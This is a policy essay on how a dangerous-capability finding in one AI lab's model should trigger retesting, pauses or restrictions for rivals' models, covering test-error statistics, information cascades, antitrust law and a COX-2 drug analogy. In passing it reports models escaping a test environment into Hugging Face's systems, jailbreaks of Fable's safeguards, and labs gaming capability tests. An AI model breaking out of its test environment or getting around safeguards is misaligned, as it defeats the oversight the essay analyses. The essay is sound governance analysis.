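For an open-weight model awaiting release, a month's delay still loses 1 unit if the model is harmless. But releasing a dangerous model causes all 12 units of harm, because no one can recall the copies. With a perfect test, delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/13, or about 8%. The test's errors raise that threshold to about 13%. The chance here is 41%, so officials should hold the release. The threshold would be even lower if the harm continued for longer than a year.

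The weakest assumption here is that harm is spread evenly over a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that some AI harms, such as those from a biological weapon, could be irreversible or global. Other industries became safer by learning from accidents, but harms like these could leave no chance to learn. Because a single month of access to a closed model could cause most of the damage, officials should suspend access even when the chance that the model is dangerous is much lower than 50%.

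A long restriction is also harder to justify if a comparable open-weight model will soon be released. Chinese open-weight models came close to some of Mythos Preview's results within three to five months. If a comparable open-weight model will be out in four months, restricting a closed one for a year prevents only about four months of harm. In the example, this cuts H from 12 to 4 and raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. Lifting the restriction after four months would cut C to 4 as well and return the threshold to 50%. A short restriction with a fixed end can therefore be worthwhile when a long one isn't, especially if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

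### How one mistake becomes many

The 93% figure for a rival that tests positive assumes that errors in its test are unrelated to errors in the source model's test. Suppose any false alarm on the source model came from solutions posted online, and half of the rivals without the capability would find them too. A rival that tests positive then has a 68% chance of having the capability. A negative result is affected much less and still lowers the chance to about 9%. Officials can reduce this problem by giving the rival new tasks of the same kind.

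Evaluators can also spread an error by trusting each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory of how this happens. In its simplest model, people take turns choosing between two actions. Each person has a private clue, and all the clues are equally likely to be right. Each person also sees the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

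In model testing, the clues are test results. Ann's test is positive, so she declares the model dangerous. Bob's test is also positive, so he agrees. Carol's test is negative, but she can infer that Ann and Bob both had positive results. Two results outweigh her one, so she declares the model dangerous too. Dan knows that Carol would have said this whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her verdict and, like her, follows Ann and Bob. Everyone after him does the same. An official might count twenty evaluators who consider the model dangerous, but their agreement is based on two tests.

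This is an informational cascade, a situation in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. If each test is right with probability q, and the two verdicts are equally likely at the start, the chance that the cascade reaches the right verdict is:

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

When q is 70%, a cascade is right about 84% of the time, however many evaluators join. A majority vote among 11 separate tests of the same quality would be right about 92% of the time, and more tests would raise that figure. Cascades also start quickly. Even when the tests are little better than guesses, an average of fewer than four evaluators act on their own results before one begins.

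Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. If Carol published her negative result, that might be enough to change Dan's mind. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see all the earlier clues, they eventually settle on the right answer. Reporting scores or probabilities instead of only "dangerous" or "safe" can also help. But publishing results does not fix a shared flaw, since twenty honest evaluators who use the same leaked tasks may all make the same mistake.

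It is unclear whether a cascade influenced the events of June 2026. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Those findings would be strong evidence if the six companies had worked separately, but much weaker evidence if the other five had repeated Amazon's method.

Officials may also feel pressure to treat rivals alike, because restricting one company looks like favouritism if similar products stay on sale. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. An official can answer such criticism by restricting the other companies too, without any new evidence about their models. In the ten-model example, this response to a false alarm would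 add nine or ten needless restrictions. Applying the same test and threshold to every company would also be fair, and it would still allow different results.

### Missed dangers

A missed danger can spread the same way. If the source model has the capability but the test misses it, about six of the ten rivals have it too, and no finding prompts anyone to check them. Even a correct negative result on the source model is weak evidence about its rivals, since in the example it lowers each rival's chance of having the capability only from 10% to 5%. Two mistaken verdicts that a model is safe can also start a cascade.

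*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe mathematically how testers miss dangers. They place dangers on a single scale, y, and assume that testers report the highest level they detect. Tests in their model never overstate the danger, but they can miss it. If a model has reached level y_t, and tests around level u detect danger at a rate r(u), the chance of noticing that the model has passed a threshold y* is:

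1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

Just after the model crosses the threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is close to zero. Suppose models rise one level a month and r stays at 0.5. Testers then have a 50% chance of noticing within about 1.4 months and a 90% chance within 4.6 months. By then, open-weight models could have caught up.

Bova and colleagues also simulate competition between labs, which reduces the time and money spent on new tests. Estimates of danger can look accurate for a while because the early tests were good, then suddenly fall behind the real danger as models become too capable for those tests. The researchers recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers, because concentrating on either leaves a gap.

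Labs can catch more dangers by acting early, but they will also raise more false alarms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers, in which a lab treats certain test results as a sign that a model may soon reach a threshold. Suppose an earlier trigger detects 97% of dangerous models instead of 90%, but also flags 20% of safe models instead of 5%. A positive result then means only a 35% chance that the source model has the capability and a 24% chance that a rival does. Anthropic acted on a similar principle when it applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This was sensible for its own model, but a regulator should take into account that findings from a lab that is quick to take precautions are weaker evidence about other labs' models.

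### What labs would gain from testing, hiding and reporting

A rule that restricts only models with positive tests gives labs a reason not to test. In the example, a lab that tests has a 13.5% chance of a positive result, which it can avoid by not testing. A cross-lab trigger can give the source model's rivals a reason to test. If they face a restriction because of the 41% figure, each has about a 60% chance of getting it lifted by testing negative.

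But they would then want a test that is easy to pass. If a lab uses a test that detects only half of dangerous models, a negative result should lower the estimate from 41% to 27%, not to 7%. A lab with a dangerous model could also take the 90% test four times and report only its best result. If the errors were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false negative. Officials therefore need to know about every test a lab ran and how hard it tried to find the capability.

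The effect on the source lab is less clear. If regulators restrict only the lab that reports a finding, its rivals gain an advantage. Restricting the rivals too removes some of that advantage, so the lab loses less by reporting. But if one report could lead to restrictions on the whole industry, every lab would have a reason to want the others to stay quiet. Restricting the rivals probably helps the reporting lab little unless it happens quickly, because the lab loses customers until then.

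Labs could also use the trigger against each other. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. Such a warning may still be correct, and a rival may have the skill and motivation to find problems that others miss. Officials could treat the report as a reason to test, and run the same test on the reporting company's own models. This would make false or misleading reports less useful to the company and riskier for it.

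A false alarm can even weaken safeguards, because some labs, including OpenAI, may relax their own if a rival releases a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues warn that a company might do this because it has overestimated its rival's model. They add that one careless company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at the same time.

### The COX-2 painkillers

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in 2004 with COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen. That September, Merck withdrew one of them, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), because of the results of a long trial. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib in the trial, against 0.78 with a placebo.

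The danger had gone unrecognised for years. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* notes that more than 80 million people took the drug between 1999 and 2004. It multiplies that number by the trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This is probably too high, because many people took the drug for a much shorter time than the trial's patients did, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 cases.

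Missing data may have made the problem worse. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, reports of the main rofecoxib trials left out some heart attacks and deaths, and Pfizer told a 2005 hearing that its own COX-2 drug, celecoxib (Celebrex), did not cause heart attacks, even though it had unpublished evidence that the drug did. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) replied for Merck that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false".

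After Merck's withdrawal, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide what to do about celecoxib and valdecoxib (Bextra), the other COX-2 drugs on the American market. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, reviewed the evidence on each drug for the FDA. They concluded that it was best interpreted as a "class effect", meaning a risk shared by the whole group, and that the group included the older drugs. But they recommended different actions:

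| Drug | Evidence on heart attacks and strokes in 2005 | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | About double the risk in a long placebo trial | Expert review before any return to the market |
| Celecoxib | 2.5 to 3.4 times the risk in one long trial, but 1.1 times in a nearly identical one | Keep on sale, with a warning that cites its own data |
| Valdecoxib | No long trials; about double the risk after heart bypass surgery | Withdraw |
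| Older prescription drugs | Hardly any long placebo trials | Keep on sale with a prominent warning, and gather more data |

The decision rule helps explain these choices. A needless warning does little harm, so weak evidence was enough to put one on every prescription drug in the group. Withdrawal needed a stronger reason. Valdecoxib also caused rare but life-threatening skin reactions and had no proven advantage over the other drugs, so patients would lose little without it. The FDA announced that Pfizer had agreed to suspend sales of the drug.

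*NSAID choice* (Reed and Nissen, 2019) describes how the FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but required a separate safety trial. The trial, called PRECISION, randomly assigned 24,081 patients to celecoxib, ibuprofen or naproxen. *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics* reports that 2.3% of patients on celecoxib had one of the cardiovascular events the trial was designed to count, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. A later analysis, described in *Celecoxib exerts protective effects in the vascular endothelium*, found that the COX-2 drugs as a group looked riskier than the older drugs only when the analysis included rofecoxib. Withdrawing celecoxib in 2005 because of rofecoxib's results would therefore probably have been a mistake, at least for patients who would have switched to ibuprofen or naproxen.

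However, the PRECISION results came out only in 2016, and because the trial had no placebo group, it could show that celecoxib was about as safe as the alternatives but not that any of the three drugs was safe. *A genomic exploration identifies mechanisms that may explain adverse cardiovascular effects* adds that almost 70% of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug during the trial. Patients on celecoxib also took only about 200 mg a day, while the studies that had found a danger used 400 to 800 mg. Testing a drug at a low dose is much like testing a model with a small token budget, and the older trials remain the better evidence for the higher doses.

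## Who can act, and by what steps

In 2005 the FDA could act on every painkiller in the class because it already had legal power over all of them. No US agency has comparable powers designed for AI models, so the most detailed plan for acting on several labs' models at once relies largely on the labs.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one lab finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, all the leading labs should stop certain work until they have dealt with it. Their scheme has five steps:

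1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. The others take similar precautions where appropriate.
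5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During a pause, labs would hold back new releases, stop training and fine-tuning the models concerned, restrict access to similar models already in use, and withhold related research papers. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model, so labs in the scheme would have to keep the weights of their leading models private.

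Alaga and Schuett suggest that models could be similar in architecture, size, training data or computing power, but they leave open which measures and cut-offs to use. If "similar" had meant "trained with similar computing power" in April 2026, the Mythos Preview finding would probably have stopped work at Google and Meta, even though their models scored zero on one of the hacking tests where Mythos Preview succeeded.

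The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | How other labs find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | The results are public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
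| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think labs should eventually be legally required to pause. Until then they favour the mutual auditor, which they consider close to the best balance between what would be useful and what labs might accept.

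### Objections to a pause

A model can do damage before its release, which is a reply to the objection that there is no need to stop developing a model nobody has released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Labs also use their unreleased models internally, and thieves may steal them.

A second worry is that a pause would let China catch up. The 2023 paper gave three reasons not to worry much: pauses would be short, US chip controls held Chinese companies back, and those companies had less reason to build language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason is weaker now. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones at hacking, so a one-month pause would still leave American labs ahead, but a six-month pause might let Chinese labs catch up.

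Labs could also abuse the scheme. A leading lab might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging one might do it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers. This should expose an invented finding, but it does little to stop a lab from announcing a real one at the most convenient time.

A pause also does not stop progress completely. Researchers barred from large training runs can improve their methods on small ones, then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ends. Safety research can also make models more capable, since training a model on human feedback tends to make it more useful as well as safer. The proposed remedy is to limit the computing power and data labs use during a pause, but this would also slow the safety research the pause is meant to allow.

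Auditing is profitable, so unless the law makes the mutual auditor the only one, others will enter the market and labs can choose a lenient one. The proposal allows for several auditors, but they would find it hard to agree on a common danger threshold. A client that lost a great deal of money in a pause might also sue the auditor that ordered it.

Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one on sale. The version of GPT-4 that outside auditors examined before release differed from the version OpenAI launched. An auditor could compare the tested and released models' answers to a secret set of questions, or ask the company that rents out the chips to confirm that the models' parameters match.

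Support for pausing looks strong except when it involves competitors. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while letting labs scrutinise each other's work was one of the least popular ideas. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to large training runs in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

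### Why a pause may be illegal

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning they won't consider any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

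A coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement among competitors to restrict supply. If three labs sign a pausing agreement and one fails a test, the other two withdraw products that have not failed any test. Customers then have fewer products to choose from because of a contract among the sellers. A judge might see little difference between this and three steel mills agreeing that if one has to close for repairs, they will all close.

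The risk varies between the four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing** is fairly safe, because a company that decides for itself has not agreed to anything with a competitor.
- **A pausing agreement** carries the highest risk, since the labs promise each other to restrict supply.
- **A mutual auditor** is easier to defend, because each lab signs only with the auditor. But one lab's failed test still cuts another lab's output, and a court may look at that effect rather than at who signed which contract.
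- **A legal requirement** largely removes the problem. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett thought that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but stressed that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, and points out that all such schemes need firm commitments, a duty to notify, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating to make a pause work, and that a prosecutor would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

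Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good. A court might see catastrophic AI risks differently, since most of the potential victims are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who needn't follow federal policy. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void.

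The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked for protection for safety work. Officials could at least use the guidance to tell labs when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, though it wouldn't bind the state attorneys general.

A lab that delays a release at the government's request, as OpenAI did in June, probably faces less legal risk than one that delays under a deal with a rival. This is a good reason for a public body to receive the findings and decide which other labs to contact.

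### What labs can already do

Labs can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That December, OpenAI said it was working more with other companies on cybersecurity threats, partly through the Forum, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Members also have some common vocabulary, since each has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

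A warning sent this way doesn't require anyone to retest or restrict a model. Alaga and Schuett wanted the Forum to go much further and make pausing a condition of membership. Moonshot and Z.ai also aren't members of the Forum.

Companies' safety frameworks are another possible way for a finding at one lab to affect models at others. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for feedback from governments and from industry bodies such as the Forum, so another lab's finding could influence how OpenAI assesses its own models. However, the clauses about rivals' releases mostly let a company relax its safeguards. The EU code comes closer to a cross-lab trigger because it requires reassessment after a serious incident with a similar model.

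On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the signatories accepted: monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies, which include Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It does not create a shared auditor, and each company can pick its own.

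### Is METR a shared auditor?

METR now works inside two leading labs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

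This gives METR part of what the mutual auditor would need:

| What the mutual auditor would have | What METR has |
|---|---|
| Tests of every leading model from all participating labs | Access at two labs, within an agreed scope at OpenAI |
| Permission to tell other labs about a failed test | Public reports, which the lab concerned can redact |
| Labs that must pause when another lab's model fails | No such commitment |
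| A decision on when work can resume | No such power |

Limits on disclosure have already kept useful evidence out of a report. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. This concern is serious, because a detailed warning about a dangerous capability can also show others how to develop it. But an auditor could usually leave out those details. OpenAI would need to know which ability had crossed which threshold on what kind of test, but not how Anthropic had trained the model.

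METR might still be able to help informally. If its staff found a new ability at Anthropic, they could look for the same thing at OpenAI without explaining why, as long as the agreed scope allowed it. But using one client's secrets to guide work at another could breach confidentiality terms. Both labs would do better to agree in advance to let METR send a short, standard notice. Salvaggio also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic commissioned the November report. So METR is well placed to become a shared auditor but is not one yet.

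### The executive order of 2 June

The US government set up its own process just before the events of June. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.

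Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

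For a cross-lab trigger, the most useful part is the common test. Officials don't have to decide whether GPT-5.6 resembles Mythos if they can give both models the same tasks and compare the scores with one threshold. The order has three weaknesses for this purpose:

- It covers only hacking, so a finding about pathogens would not make a model "covered".
- It concentrates on models awaiting release, while some abilities turn out to be common among models already on sale.
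- The tests are classified. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate", but a lab can hardly challenge a result if it doesn't know what the model did.

The promise not to require licences protected labs less than it seemed to. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to stop Anthropic's models.

### Grading jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

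- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.

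Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would be serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the exploit in Amazon's report would probably score 0, since eight other models could produce it. Officials with this scale in June would have had an equally good reason to leave Fable and the other eight models alone.

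The scale is less suited to a danger that several labs share. As with the three models that can each disable a power grid, each lab could point to the others and claim a low capability gain. A reviewer could raise the level, but the criteria don't require it. The draft also measures breadth by the number of targets and tasks, and leaves out how many companies' models the technique works on. If it included that number, officials would know whether to contact one lab or ten. Officials could also measure capability gain against the tools that would remain if all the affected models were restricted together.

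When a researcher finds a jailbreak in one lab's model, other labs need a way to hear about it. Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected companies, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But the programme covers only hacking, and most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks, which would let officials check rival models even if the researcher told only Anthropic.

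### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He would also let the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

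Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His objection may not apply to coordinated pausing, which would affect only some models and end when the labs had made them safe.

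A law like this would make findings at one lab much easier to act on at another. Every leading lab would have recent tests of its own models, and on-site evaluators who could repeat them. The waiting period would give officials time to check other labs' models before the source lab used its new model to build a stronger one. Labs that complied would face little antitrust risk because their duties would come from a statute.

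Anthropic had already shown Congress a draft bill with a narrower test for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

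A finding in one lab's model would rarely be enough to meet that test for another lab's model. If the other model has only a 41% chance of sharing the capability, as in the earlier example, it is hard to call the danger imminent. But Commerce would learn from the 72-hour report what to look for in other labs' models, which may be the report's main value here.

Reactions to the outline have been mixed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

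Some of the criticism predates the outline. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race. In mid-November, Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) complained that nobody knew what "pacing" would mean in practice and warned that policymakers might adopt a flawed mechanism if no one had prepared a better one.

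The concern about regulatory capture is fair when it comes to who writes the thresholds, because a large lab can afford embedded evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a small one can. It is a weaker objection to common tests, because a lab could use them to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability and so keep it on the market.

### Three designs for a cross-lab trigger

A government could respond to a finding in three main ways. It could restrict similar models automatically, require retests while temporary safeguards are in place, or only make sure other labs know. No existing law sets out any of these in full. The versions below are one workable set of terms. Where possible, their time limits come from the draft bill, the executive order and the EU code.

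| | Automatic restriction | Retesting with temporary safeguards | Notification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence needed** | An independent tester repeats the finding on new tasks, and the candidate shares the source model's parameters or has similar scores in the same subject | One credible finding with its test conditions, and a candidate with roughly similar general or subject scores | A finding that crosses the source lab's own threshold |
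| **Deadline** | Immediate effect; ends after 30 days unless a test of the candidate confirms the danger | Safeguards within 72 hours; test result within 20 working days | The source lab reports within 72 hours; no deadline for the others |
| **Right to rebut** | The developer can submit evidence at once, and officials must answer within five working days | The developer sees the method and the transcripts, and can ask for one repeat by a different tester | None needed, since nobody has imposed anything |
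| **Condition for release** | The candidate tests below the threshold, or its developer adds safeguards that outside testers can't break | The same, and the temporary safeguards also end if the tester misses the deadline | The developer decides |

The safeguards in the middle column might be stricter filters, or identity checks for customers who want to use the model for hacking or virology. The developer of an open-weight model would instead have to withhold the weights until the test result arrived.

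**Speed.** Automatic restriction protects people soonest, but temporary safeguards can start almost as quickly if labs prepare them in advance. Notification is quick but protects nobody until a lab acts on it. A month of testing is short compared with the usual lag of open-weight models but would sometimes be too slow for closed models such as GPT-5.5.

**Error.** The ten untested rivals in the earlier example give a sense of the trade-off. About four of them have the dangerous capability. Automatic restriction would take all ten off the market for a month, six of them needlessly. Suppose that temporary safeguards prevent 80% of the harm and cost customers a tenth as much as a withdrawal. Let c be what customers lose when one model is unavailable for a month, and h the harm that one dangerous model does in a month without extra safeguards. The month then costs:

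- automatic restriction: 10c
- retesting with safeguards: 10 × 0.1c + 4.1 × 0.2h = c + 0.82h

Restriction is better only if h is more than about 11 times c. After the month, officials would have the same test results and make the same mistakes under either design, so the choice depends almost entirely on how much damage a model could do in the first few weeks. Safeguards seem sufficient for most hacking tools. But for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, h might be hundreds of times c, and withdrawing it during the test would be reasonable.

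Notification works less well because some labs will ignore it. If six of the ten labs test their models and act on the results while the other four do nothing, about 1.9 dangerous models stay on sale without restrictions, compared with 0.4 if all ten test. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because labs that expect a bad result have the most reason not to test.

Automatic restriction is unfair to other labs because it penalizes them for a result they had no part in. They have to prove that their models lack the capability while their customers leave. It also gives the reporting lab more power over its competitors than retesting or notification would. Retesting spreads the burden more evenly if officials give every lab the same test, with a new version for the source lab, and pay for testing at small labs. Notification puts careful labs at a disadvantage because they spend money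 on tests and safeguards while careless labs keep selling.

In 2026, restricting similar models would have led to very different results from retesting them. After Amazon's report, a loosely worded automatic rule could have shut down all eight models that reproduced the exploit, while a retest would have shown no reason to restrict any of them. After the Mythos Preview announcement, retesting would have confirmed the concern about GPT-5.5's hacking ability and probably cleared Google's and Meta's models.

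Retesting is therefore the best general rule, but going straight to a restriction is justified in two situations. The first is when a version is built on the source model's parameters, because the capability very probably carries over. The second is when an open-weight model is about to come out, because nobody can reverse its release.

A US rule would have limited reach over Chinese labs. American and British officials can test Kimi or GLM without anyone's permission once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to withhold them. For those models, notification may be the only option for now. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If officials also used it to share findings of dangerous capabilities, a lab like Moonshot could test its next model for them before publishing the weights.
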